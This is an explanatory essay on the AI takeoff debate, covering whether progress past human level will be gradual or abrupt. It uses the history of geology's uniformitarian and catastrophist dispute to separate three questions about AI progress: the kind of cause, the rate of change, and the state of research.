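# Is AI progress gradual or catastrophic? Kind, rate and state in the takeoff debate

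## What the takeoff debate is about

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. Some people expect gradual progress, with each system a little better than the last and years to notice and adjust. Others expect an enormous change in a short time, with little warning. Most of the debate took place on blogs and internet forums among a fairly small group, though economists, forecasters and policy researchers have since joined.

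How people should prepare depends on whether takeoff is gradual or sudden, as Scott Alexander (2022) explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If it is gradual, people can test weaker systems and learn from them, so the useful work is building the capacity to steer governments and companies. If it is sudden, whoever builds the first powerful system needs the safety theory ready in advance, because there will be no chance for trial and error.

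### The vocabulary of AI progress

A capability is anything an AI system can do, from translating a sentence to running a research project. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, tests expert-level knowledge across 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on MMLU in 2020 and that several models had passed 86 percent by 2024, compared with around 90 percent for human experts. The scores then bunched together, so people could barely use MMLU to distinguish the best models, a problem researchers call saturation. Saturation makes the pace of progress harder to judge, because scores that flatten near 90 percent may reflect the limits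 of the test rather than those of the models.

In AI, compute means computing power. Training compute is the total calculation used to make a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Inference compute is the calculation a finished model uses each time it runs, and using more of it on a hard problem often improves the answer. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which gives the same capability with less compute or more capability with the same amount.

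Recursive self-improvement is when AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for much more than a machine rewriting its own code alone. He includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. By this broad definition, it has already begun. Ord's examples include the use of AI in 2022 to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the arithmetic at the core of neural networks), and more recent systems that help write the code for new AI and run experiments to improve it.

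Timelines and diffusion are easy to confuse with takeoff. Timelines are about when AI reaches human level, which is where takeoff starts. Diffusion is how quickly the economy adopts existing capabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that takeoff can happen without rapid diffusion, since capabilities could advance quickly inside a few laboratories while the economy outside looked much as before.

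### From Good's explosion to gradualists and catastrophists

The idea of an abrupt takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He wrote that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

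The most widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

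This short argument leaves a lot out. The reasoning is the same whether one generation of machines takes an hour or ten years to design the next. It also doesn't guarantee that the improvements stay large. If each step gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain.

Good also had a second, less quoted idea, that later machines would devise new principles for their successors. He declined to guess what those principles would be, though he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a decent guess today. This change of principles is distinct from the feedback loop, which the founding paper also describes.

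The modern debate dates from 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question before thousands of blog readers. In Alexander's telling, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which various people improve various technologies over decades and no single moment counts as the change. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to unimaginably superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. But Hanson also expected that AI could bring fast growth. According to Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he thought it could cut the time world output takes to double from about 25 years to months. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether one project would pull far ahead of everyone else.

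The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their duration in 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual case in 2018, and Christiano and Yudkowsky debated at length in 2021. The labels "gradualist" and "catastrophist" appear in forum writing about the 2021 debate. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes gradualists as expecting continuous progress without sharp discontinuities, and catastrophists as expecting a phase transition, like water turning to steam, at around human-level AI. Alexander wrote similarly of a "gradualist torch" that had passed from Hanson to Christiano. He added that Christiano was a gradualist only in relative terms, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

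"Catastrophic" here means abrupt, whether or not the change is harmful. The word is easy to misread, especially because Yudkowsky, the best-known catastrophist, also thinks AI will probably destroy the world. An overnight leap that cured most diseases would be catastrophic in this sense, while a slide into ruin over forty years would be gradual.

### Several questions inside "fast or slow"

Barnett's catalogue has more than ten definitions of takeoff, and they do not all measure the same thing. Bostrom's definition measures the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to strongly superintelligent AI. He called takeoff fast if this took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Christiano's definition measures how quickly world output doubles.

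The same forecast can be called slow or moderate, depending on the scale. The researcher Tom Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Bostrom's scale would make this moderate, but others, including Alexander, had called it "slow". To make up for this, Alexander compared it in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

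Whether progress jumps is a separate question from how long it takes. The usual test, from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the past trend, a single advance delivers at once. If a score has risen five points a year and one new system adds fifty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes self-improvement as a feedback loop in which each step makes the next steps easier and so faster. Such a loop could go very fast without strictly being a discontinuity.

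A smooth takeoff might even arrive sooner than an abrupt one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained that people had come to say "slow" when they meant "smooth". If progress is smooth, AI that is only somewhat useful for research already speeds research up, whereas if progress is abrupt, nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon only weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner, but that is enough to make "slow" a bad word for it.

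Then there is the shape of the curve. Let A stand for capability on some chosen measure. A common model is

dA/dt = kAʳ

which makes the speed of improvement depend on the capability already there. Ord works through the cases. With r = 1 growth is exponential, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. With r above 1 the doublings get shorter and the curve runs up to infinity at a definite date. Take r = 2 and a first doubling of twelve months. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and the whole infinite series fits inside two years.

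Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually become infinite, since something would run out first, but a model like this could still fit a long stretch of real progress. He also finds a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite by a finite date. If A grows at the rate A log A, the doubling times shorten much more slowly. Starting from A = 2 with a first doubling of twelve months, the next ones take about seven months, five, and a little under four, but A never becomes infinite by any finite date. "Faster than exponential" therefore covers both growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't, and none of these curves has a jump in it.

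### Separating sudden from fast

A 2020 LessWrong essay on whether AI progress would be discontinuous argued that people had been conflating "sudden" with "fast". According to the essay, almost everyone in the debate agreed that progress would be very fast once human-level AI existed, but they disagreed about how AI would reach that point. The author's follow-up, *Modelling Continuous Progress*, turned the distinction into a small mathematical model.

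The model adapts a formula of Bostrom's, in which intelligence rises with the effort that goes into improving it and falls back with the difficulty of the job. In one line it comes to

dI/dt = cI + s · f(I) · I²

where I is the intelligence of the AI system. The first term is the contribution of the outside world, meaning human researchers. The second is the system's contribution to its own improvement. The function f(I) runs from 0, when AI cannot help at all, to 1, when it can turn its whole intelligence to the task. One setting controls how steeply f rises, anywhere from a gentle slope to a vertical step at human level, and that is suddenness. The factor s controls how powerful self-improvement is once it gets going, and that is speed. Either can change while the other stays put.

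With a gentle slope, growth picks up earlier. In one run, human-level AI arrives at 1.5 units of time, compared with sometime after 2 with the vertical step. This agrees with Raemon's hunch, although the model more or less guarantees it, because any help from AI before the threshold can only bring the threshold closer. The author then scaled the results to the world economy, an assumption the essay calls irresponsible. In a smooth run, the economy doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one. In the abrupt run, it doubled twice at the ordinary pace of 23 years, then suddenly doubled in one year.

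A commenter objected that the real disagreement was about locality, meaning whether takeoff happens in a single project or across the whole world. The author replied that locality follows from suddenness. Yudkowsky's side expects human-level AI to depend on a few novel insights, so it regards self-improvement as close to all-or-nothing and expects one project to shoot ahead.

That reply recombines some of what the model had separated. It contains a claim about causes (new insights), a claim about conditions (AI can now do the research) and a claim about the curve (a sudden gain), each supposedly leading to the next, though none has to. A laboratory could hand nearly all its research to AI systems that then improve AI in the ordinary way, with more compute and better algorithms. Conditions would have changed completely without any new kind of cause. Or somebody could discover a new principle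 that performs badly for its first few years, and the curve would barely bend. The equation doesn't distinguish such cases, because f(I) rises in the same way whatever makes it rise. Nor does the essay's definition of discontinuous progress as a switch to a "new growth mode", since a mode can be new because of what drives it or because of the circumstances it runs in.

People tend to hold these beliefs together. *Continuity Assumptions*, another forum essay, acknowledges that assuming continuity on one dimension doesn't require assuming it on another, but finds that the assumptions are strongly correlated in practice. Its author guesses that they come from deep-seated habits in how people do mathematics more than from specific observations of the world. Geologists once had a similarly confused debate about the history of the Earth, which historians of geology separated into three independent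 assumptions that combine into eight possible systems.

The debate was fairly theoretical while AI did little of its own research. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ord notes that the leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of designing and building its successor. Earlier in the year Sarma and colleagues had named two signs that would undercut the longer forecasts, which were AI completing multiweek software projects by itself and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Outsiders cannot easily check the second, because the best evidence, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes, belongs to the companies. Ord lists several proposals for restricting self-improvement, including a cap on how much capability may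 increase per month. Such a cap could hold back a steady acceleration but would do much less about a jump that happens inside a single training run.

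## How geologists separated kind, rate and state

In 1830 the British geologist Charles Lyell began publishing *Principles of Geology*, in which he tried to explain past changes to the Earth's surface by causes that still operate. Two years later the Cambridge scholar William Whewell reviewed the second volume anonymously. He asked whether the intensity of geological change had been uniform, averaged over long periods, or whether there had been "epochs of paroxysmal and catastrophic action" separated by calmer periods. He expected the question to split geologists into two sects, which he named the Uniformitarians and the Catastrophists.

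Whewell was asking only about intensity, but his word "uniformitarianism" soon took on other meanings, as Romano (2015) shows in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*. Some geologists used it for constant rates and others for constant laws of nature. Still others used it for the idea that the Earth has no overall direction of change, or for everything Lyell believed. Historians eventually had to separate the claims in Lyell's doctrine to work out what people had been arguing about.

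### Lyell's four claims

In 1972 the historian Martin Rudwick identified four separate claims in the *Principles*, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used his list in 1987.

Uniformity of law means that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places, so water ran downhill a billion years ago for the same reason it does now. Uniformity of process means that the Earth was shaped in the past by causes people can still observe today, such as volcanoes building mountains out of lava. Geologists also call this actualism, where "actual" has its older meaning of "present-day".

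Uniformity of rate, or gradualism, means that these causes have always worked at about their present pace, so that a mountain range rises through many ordinary earthquakes. Lyell accepted that local disasters happen but denied that the whole Earth had ever gone through short bursts of violent change. Uniformity of state means that these changes have no overall direction. Land wears away in one place and rises in another, so the planet always looks much the same.

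Lyell had decent evidence for gradualism. Whewell's *History of the Inductive Sciences* describes how Lyell, on a tour of France and Italy that he began in 1828, found shells of living Mediterranean species 2,000 feet above the sea on the island of Ischia. The rock must have risen that far after those species appeared, and the earthquakes that still shook the region seemed able to raise it, given enough time. Some apparent breaks in the record also disappeared when geologists examined other places. In parts of England, the rocks above the coal seemed to follow a sudden upheaval, but in Yorkshire and Durham the coal formation passed smoothly into the one above it.

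Uniformity of state was much less well supported. Lyell applied it even to life, and denied that the fossils showed any progress from simpler to more complex creatures. He thought mammals were missing from the older rocks because fossils are rare and scattered. His contemporaries found this hard to believe, and the geologist Henry De la Beche made fun of it in a cartoon of a "Professor Ichthyosaurus".

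Lyell himself combined some of these claims. O'Hara's *A Brief History of Geology* cites an 1829 letter to the geologist Roderick Murchison in which Lyell stated as a single principle that only present causes have ever acted and that they have never acted with a different energy. But someone can accept the first part without the second. For example, a person who thinks ancient volcanoes worked like modern ones but were much bigger agrees with Lyell about process and disagrees with him about rate.

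### Huggett's eight systems

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepted that the laws of nature are constant, but they disagreed about three other claims. The geographer Huggett (1990), in *Catastrophism*, combined these claims in a table. Causes are either of the same kind as today's or of a different kind, rates are either constant or changing, and the state of the Earth is either steady or changing in one direction. This gives eight possible systems, each of which had at least one supporter.

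| Kind of cause | State | Rate | System | Promoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | Steady | Constant | Actualistic non-directional gradualism | Most of Hutton, Playfair, Lyell |
| Same as today | Steady | Changing | Actualistic non-directional catastrophism | Hall |
| Same as today | Directional | Constant | Actualistic directional gradualism | A small part of Hutton, Cotta, Darwin |
| Same as today | Directional | Changing | Actualistic directional catastrophism | Hooke, Steno, Lehmann, Pallas, de Saussure, Werner and the geognosists, Élie de Beaumont and followers |
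| Different | Steady | Constant | Non-actualistic non-directional gradualism | Carpenter |
| Different | Steady | Changing | Non-actualistic non-directional catastrophism | Bonnet, Cuvier |
| Different | Directional | Constant | Non-actualistic directional gradualism | De Maillet, Buffon |
| Different | Directional | Changing | Non-actualistic directional catastrophism | Restoration cosmogonists, English diluvialists, scriptural geologists |

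The table covers only the inorganic Earth, so it includes Darwin for his views on rocks. "Geognosists" were students of rock formations in Abraham Gottlob Werner's tradition. "Restoration cosmogonists" were late 17th-century writers such as Thomas Burnet, who wrote a history of the world based on the Bible. The diluvialists believed in a great flood, usually Noah's.

Comparing O'Hara's table with Huggett's shows how much Whewell's two labels leave out. O'Hara classes three geologists as uniformitarians and seven as catastrophists, and puts a question mark beside William Smith. Werner and the French anatomist Georges Cuvier are both catastrophists in O'Hara's table, but in Huggett's they differ on kind and state. Lyell and Darwin are both uniformitarians, but they differ on state. The catastrophist James Hall is closer to Lyell, from whom he differs only on rate, than to the diluvialists,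 from whom he differs on both kind and state.

Werner's theory is a good example of catastrophism with familiar causes. He taught at a German mining school in the late 18th century. According to Encyclopedia of Ideas' *Uniformitarianism and Catastrophism* (2020), he believed that the Earth had cooled from a molten mass, leaving a granite surface, and that an ocean as deep as the mountains are high then covered it. He thought some rocks formed as chemicals came out of solution in this ocean, and later ones, such as limestone and sandstone, as sediment settled.

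These causes are all familiar. Hot things still cool, and sediment still settles to the bottom of the sea. But the planet's condition has changed, from a molten ball to a flooded one to the present continents. Huggett also counts Werner's rates as changing, presumably because so much of the rock formed while the great ocean was still there. Werner was wrong about the granite. In 1788 James Hutton found a place in the Scottish Highlands where molten granite had pushed into layered rock, so the granite was younger than the rock around it. This was a problem for Werner's sequence of events, but someone could still have believed in familiar causes and a direction to Earth's history.

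Hall's row differs only slightly from Hutton's own theory. Hutton believed in an endless cycle in which land wears down, sediment hardens on the sea floor, and heat raises it into new land. Whewell points out that Hutton never claimed the forces that raise continents were of the same order as modern earthquakes, though Hutton took them to be of the same kind. Keeping the cycle but making the uplift violent gives catastrophism with present-day causes and no overall direction.

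In a passage quoted in *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow, 2026), Murchison, another of O'Hara's catastrophists, agreed with Lyell about the constancy of nature's laws and about reasoning from the present to the past. But he thought the rocks showed that there had been, at intervals, "causes in action of much greater intensity" than any human had seen.

It isn't always clear whether a cause is different in kind or only bigger. The French geologist Léonce Élie de Beaumont argued in 1829 that whole mountain chains had risen suddenly, with the Pyrenees rising in a single movement at the same time as the Alps. Huggett puts him among those who relied on present-day kinds of cause. But Encyclopedia of Ideas describes such events as having no counterpart in modern experience, and Whewell discusses him alongside geologists who thought the forces that raised the Alps must have been very different from any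 now operating. Huggett's placement makes sense if "kind" refers to the mechanism, whatever its size, but if a big enough difference in size counts as a difference in kind, Élie de Beaumont belongs four rows lower in the table.

Cuvier more clearly doubted that present causes were enough. He found layers around Paris that alternated between freshwater and saltwater species, and inferred a series of great revolutions in which, as he put it, "the thread of induction was broken". The diluvialists went further. In 1823 William Buckland, who taught Lyell at Oxford, interpreted deposits in the English Midlands as relics of the biblical Flood. According to Darwin Online's *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, few geologists still believed this by 1830, and in the 1840s they reinterpreted the deposits as the work of glaciers. Lyell was right that a familiar kind of cause could explain the deposits,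 but the ice-covered Midlands were in a very different state from today's.

### Rules of method and claims of fact

In his first scientific paper, in 1965, Gould distinguished two meanings of "uniformitarianism". Methodological uniformitarianism is the rule that scientists should assume natural laws are the same at all times and places. Substantive uniformitarianism is the claim that the Earth has changed at slow and steady rates. Gould thought geologists could drop the word, because the rule applies to every science and doesn't need its own name in geology, and the claim was wrong.

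When Gould returned to the subject in 1987, he classed law and process as matters of method, and rate and state as matters of fact. He reasoned that nobody can observe in a cliff that the laws of nature are constant. Geologists have to assume that before they can learn anything from the cliff. But they can check whether its layers built up slowly instead of assuming it.

Gould then wrote that Lyell had "pulled a fast one", which he called perhaps the neatest trick of rhetoric in the history of science. By Gould's account, Lyell had called all four claims "uniformity" and argued for the two that any working scientist had to accept, and readers who agreed with those came to believe the other two as well.

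Dresow makes a good case that this story is at least half wrong. Lyell did slide from constant laws to constant intensities, but the readers who mattered noticed. Adam Sedgwick, a leading catastrophist, told the Geological Society of London in 1831 that Lyell had confused the unchanging laws of matter with the changing results of their combinations. Murchison drew the same distinction. Lyell's view also didn't dominate geology from the 1830s onwards, though Gould's generation tended to suppose it did. By the early 20th century it was a minority position in the United States, where the leading theory was that the Earth went through periodic upheavals.

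Lyell's argument was bad, but it probably fooled fewer people than Gould thought. The mistake is still worth knowing about. It is sensible to explain things by causes we know, but that doesn't show how fast those causes used to work.

Whewell thought Lyell had pushed even the advice too far. He agreed that geologists shouldn't assume catastrophes without evidence, but he objected to treating it as a virtue to reject any difference between past and present intensities. Geologists know causes only by their effects, he argued, so the Alps show what the Earth's forces can do as much as Mount Etna does. He saw no reason to make Etna the standard just because people have been around to watch it. If the evidence showed that a mountain range had tipped over suddenly, ten thousand small earthquakes would be a poor explanation, however familiar earthquakes are.

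This objection also makes it harder to treat uniformity of process purely as a rule. No discovery could refute the rule "try known causes first", but the prediction that known causes will be enough might fail. Huggett's table uses Gould's division, labelling kind a methodological assumption and rate and state substantive claims. But whether the Earth has had processes that no longer exist looks like an ordinary question of fact, and modern geologists have treated it as one.

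### Intensity, jumps and new arrangements

In 1982 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made a longer list of six items. Naturalism (God may have started things off, but ordinary causes did the rest) and the constancy of physical law, which Mayr confusingly called "actualism", were no longer much in dispute. Directionalism is the question of state again. The other three are more interesting, because Mayr separated the intensity of causes from gradualism and added what he called configurational causes.

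Romano matches both intensity and gradualism to uniformity of rate, but a process can have one without the other. The biologist T. H. Huxley showed this in 1869 with an example that Dresow repeats. A clock is a model of uniform action, but the hammer that strikes the hour could set off a barrel of gunpowder, and with the right gearing it could strike at irregular intervals and with varying force. The mechanism would be regular throughout, yet it would produce a series of explosions. Similarly, strain on a geological fault can build up steadily for centuries and then release in a minute.

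Intensity can also change greatly without any sudden jump. Suppose volcanoes were ten times as active on the young Earth and their activity faded smoothly over a billion years. A geologist who insisted on constant intensity would call this a refutation, while one who only cared about sudden changes would call it gradual. In arguments about AI, "gradual" often means only that there are no sudden changes.

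Configurational causes are familiar factors in a new arrangement, which can produce processes that did not exist before. The idea comes from the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, whose *Historical science* (1963) distinguished the immanent properties of matter, which physics and chemistry study, from the particular configurations that matter happens to be in. He thought living things had far more complex configurations than anything inorganic, with feedback and ways of storing and transmitting information.

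The standard example is oxygen. The early atmosphere had almost no free oxygen, so iron in exposed rock did not rust as it does today. Then living things added oxygen to the air, and iron began to rust worldwide. The chemistry of iron and oxygen did not change, but a geologist would still be wrong to explain the oldest rocks by today's weathering, or to predict today's weathering from the oldest rocks.

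Sedgwick had come close to this in 1831, when he complained that Lyell's theory limited the riches of nature by the poverty of our own knowledge. He said it assumed that nature had never combined elements in ways humans had not seen, or produced forces whose effects they had not witnessed.

Geologists have disagreed about whether a configurational cause counts as the same kind of cause or a different kind. J. A. Donaldson and colleagues argued in 2002 that everything in geology is actualistic, because the laws of physics and chemistry never change, and that "non-actualistic" processes are imaginary. Romano replies that if actualism only means constant laws, it adds nothing to what every science already assumes. The useful question is whether a particular process has an analogue observable today. Some past processes don't, even though they broke no laws of nature. Romano's usage seems better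 for historical questions, because every event in the Earth's past obeyed the laws of chemistry, so pointing this out doesn't help to explain any particular event.

### What survived

Geologists kept only one of the four uniformities in full, that of constant laws. Constant rates held up worst, and the most famous evidence against them is the asteroid that hit the Earth 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period. Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed the impact in 1980. The evidence Romano lists includes a spike of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in clay from that time in Italy and many other places. Other evidence includes quartz grains deformed by shock, beads of glass from melted rock, and tsunami deposits around the Gulf of Mexico. Most scientists accept that the asteroid made the buried Chicxulub crater in Mexico, but they still argue about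 how much of the mass extinction the impact caused.

An asteroid impact doesn't require a new kind of cause, since astronomers have watched a comet hit Jupiter. In the terms of Huggett's table, the impact is evidence about rate, not evidence against actualism. Murchison was trying to make this same distinction.

The origin of the Channeled Scablands, a region of carved and stripped rock in Washington state, took longer to settle. In 1923 the geologist J Harlen Bretz argued that a gigantic flood had made them. Dams of glacial ice had collapsed and released water across the Columbia Plateau. The flood left islands of windblown silt, enormous gravel bars and interconnected channels. Other geologists resisted the idea for about forty years. In 1979 the Geological Society of America gave Bretz the Penrose Medal, its highest award. Geologists have since found signs of similar floods in Asia, in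 the English Channel and on Mars.

Romano blames the resistance on a preconception inherited directly from Lyell. In 1850 Lyell did call it illogical to suppose that running water once stripped away rock with an energy unequalled today, because erosion and deposition are parts of the same process. That argument is weak, because it shows that the removed material has to end up somewhere but not how quickly it moved. Still, the preconception can't be the whole explanation if Dresow is right that Lyell's followers were a minority in America in the 1920s. A geologist could believe in slow, worldwide upheavals over millions of years and still balk at a flood of this size.

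The asteroid and the flood don't prove the catastrophists right on Whewell's original question. Lyell allowed for individual disasters but denied that the major features of the planet came mostly from short periods of worldwide convulsion. As Romano notes, to refute that, geologists would need evidence of catastrophes concentrated in such periods and restructuring the Earth on a global scale. A single flood, however large, is not enough. Romano also declares gradualism "definitively falsified", but that applies only to the strict version, that rates never vary much. The weaker version, that most of the Earth's large features came from slow processes with occasional disasters mixed in, is roughly what geologists now believe.

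The word "catastrophism" has also become more respectable. *Discorditarianism*, a 2026 article in *GSA Today*, describes neocatastrophism, a version without the biblical associations, as an important part of the modern study of events recorded in rock layers.

Whewell spotted a problem with the weaker version of gradualism early on. If uniformity allows for violent events, it can only mean that things even out over some long cycle of violence and calm. Any claim that a rate is constant then depends heavily on the period chosen, and over a long enough period any history counts as uniform. There is also no obvious reason to think humans have observed even one full cycle. Someone who had kept records for a thousand quiet years would have an accurate average for those years but no idea how often asteroids hit.

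The evidence also went against steady state. Romano quotes a historian who judged that research already favoured a directional history in 1830, the year Lyell's first volume came out. Lyell eventually gave up steady state for living things, accepting evolution in the tenth edition of the *Principles*, but he kept it for the rocks. Since then the evidence for a directional history has become overwhelming. The atmosphere gained oxygen, and life changed the land surface and the sediments that formed on the sea floor.

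Uniformity of process works well for many processes and for some stages of the Earth's history, but it gets unreliable further back. According to work that Romano cites, asteroid impacts and the tsunamis they set off were probably the main controls on the currents that moved sediment around the globe on the very early Earth. There was no windblown silt on land and no rain of dead plankton onto the sea floor, both of which matter a great deal today. Similarly, living things have by one count gone through eight major transitions, each with a new way of packaging information and passing it between generations.

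The oxygen example shows why process and state can't be fully independent. The change in the atmosphere was a change of state that allowed new processes to start, and some of those changed the state further. Romano finds it strange that Gould never explicitly connected the two, since a planet that keeps changing in one direction will eventually have new processes. It is still possible to hold any of Huggett's eight systems, and a geologist can defend directional change with familiar causes over a limited period. That combination is much harder to defend over the whole history of the Earth, because the familiar causes are partly a result of earlier changes to the planet.

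## The three distinctions applied to AI progress

Geologists could point to a volcano as a cause, the speed at which land rises as a rate, and the condition of the whole planet as a state. AI progress has no such obvious counterparts, so each term needs a definition precise enough that two people reading the same forecast would classify it the same way.

### Kind: what drives progress

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, split the growth of training compute at the leading companies into three factors that multiply together: companies spend more on compute, better hardware provides more calculation per dollar, and better algorithms and data get more out of each calculation. If spending tripled in a year while the other two factors each doubled, a company would have the equivalent of twelve times as much compute. Progress also comes from finished models using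 more compute on each hard problem, and from human researchers, who decide what to try with a growing amount of help from AI.

Increasing any of these, however greatly, does not change the kind of cause. Huggett likewise classed the violence of Élie de Beaumont's mountain-building upheavals under rate, not kind. A company that trained a model with ten thousand times today's compute would be doing something familiar on an enormous scale.

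A new cause would be something that adds nothing noticeable to progress now. For example, somebody might work out a theory of intelligence good enough to design a powerful system on paper, with few experiments and little compute. Or AI systems might, past some threshold, gain an ability that lets them improve in a way no weaker system can. One test is to imagine telling a forecaster exactly how much compute, data and research effort there will be. The forecaster expects the same kind of cause if they think those figures would account for the progress, and a different kind if they think no amount of these inputs would be enough without some extra ingredient.

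This test is hard to apply to algorithms. Researchers find better ones every year, so a method is not a new kind of cause merely because nobody has used it before. But if "better algorithms" covers every possible discovery, no forecast could involve a new kind of cause. Geologists had the same problem when some of them defined actualism as the constancy of natural laws. Romano's question, whether a process has an analogue that people can observe today, works better. A theory that replaced trial and error would have no such analogue, so it would count as a new kind of cause. "Today" must also refer to a particular date. Late 2026 is the natural choice, since AI systems that run experiments are an observable cause now and were not ten years ago.

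### State: who does the research

Defining the state of AI as how capable it is would make the state column useless, because nearly everybody in the takeoff debate expects AI to become more capable. Almost all of them would be directionalists, and the four steady-state rows would be almost empty. This definition would also count capability twice, because the rate already measures how quickly capability rises.

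A better candidate is the conditions in which people make progress, especially the share of AI research that AI does. People disagree about how this share will change. Some expect human researchers to remain essential for decades, and others expect AI to do all of the research within a few years. Like the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, this share can also change the effects of the familiar causes without being one of them.

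The share of AI research done by AI is partly measurable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a set of metrics, the first of which is AI performance on tests of research work. Those tests mostly cover software engineering, and they show how much of the research AI could do. The claim about state concerns how much AI actually does, which may be different because a laboratory might barely use a capable system or use a mediocre one for everything.

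AI's share of the work also depends on what is counted. Suppose that writing code took up 40 percent of a researcher's week and AI now writes all of it. AI's share is 100 percent of the lines of code and 40 percent of the tasks in the old job. The researcher still works as many hours as before, because choosing experiments and interpreting the results has filled the time saved. The most useful measure for the takeoff debate is probably the share of tasks in the old job, with the list of tasks fixed at the start.

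A view is directional if it expects the part of research that needs people to keep shrinking towards nothing. It is steady if it expects people to keep a substantial part, without which research would stop. A steady state still allows change, as it did in Lyell's account of the Earth. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the balance between people and AI has moved, and anyone who believes in a steady state has to expect that shift to level off.

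There are other reasonable readings. One is the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, which would suit someone mainly interested in jobs but depends heavily on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Another is whether one project is far ahead or many are close together. Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about this, and it probably deserves its own column, since a single laboratory could pull ahead with or without automated research.

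### Rate: duration, jumps and acceleration

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes people in AI safety relied on less, because he finds them very unclear. Much of the confusion arises because "rate" can refer to at least three different things.

Duration is the time between two named levels, such as AI that can do a junior programmer's job and AI that can run a research laboratory. A jump is a move from one level to a much higher one with no time in between. Acceleration means each equal step takes less time than the one before.

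The takeoff debate doesn't use "continuous" in its mathematical sense. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that a continuous function can model even an abrupt takeoff. If a system went from human level to vastly superhuman in an afternoon, a sufficiently detailed graph would show a very steep line with no gap. So the useful question is how large a jump is compared with the earlier trend.

Huggett's column covers only whether the rate stays constant, so many people whom the forums call gradualists would count as catastrophists under it. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. Output doesn't jump, but its growth rate changes enormously, since the economy now takes more than twenty years to double.

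The answer also depends on the period considered. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. For years this doubled about every seven months, and in 2024 and 2025 it doubled roughly twice as fast. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, considers what would follow if those two years were an aberration and the old trend then returned. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. Someone who looked only at those years would conclude that the rate was changing, even though the trend over two decades would look steady apart from one two-year speedup. For takeoff, the relevant period runs from now until AI is well past human level.

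### How the measure changes the answer

Suppose a system has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every seven months. It goes to 2 hours, then 4, 8 and 16. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so progress is accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the steps are equal and the line is straight. Taking the logarithm a second time would make the steps shrink, and the same data would appear to show progress slowing down.

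This happens with any change of scale that bends. Let y(t) be a score at time t, and let g be a rule for rescaling it that is continuous and always increasing. A better model still scores higher after the rescaling, so the order survives. So does the time between two named levels, because both levels move to new numbers but the dates stay put. A literal gap in the curve remains a gap. For smooth curves, though, acceleration becomes

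(g(y))″ = g′(y) · y″ + g″(y) · (y′)²

where the marks stand for rates of change. The first term has the same sign as the original acceleration. The second depends on how the new scale bends, and it can outweigh the first. If y grows exponentially and g is the logarithm, the two terms cancel exactly. In fact, anyone can turn any smoothly rising curve into a straight line by choosing the right scale.

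Even judgments about jumps depend partly on how past progress is extrapolated. Models come out as separate releases, so every real series of scores moves in steps, and what matters is how big the steps are. Suppose the horizon has gone from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, and the next model reaches 64. That is three more doublings, or three years of progress at once. Extending a straight line in hours instead, at last year's gain of four hours, would make it fourteen years. Katja Grace's measure of discontinuity therefore depends on which curve people choose to extend.

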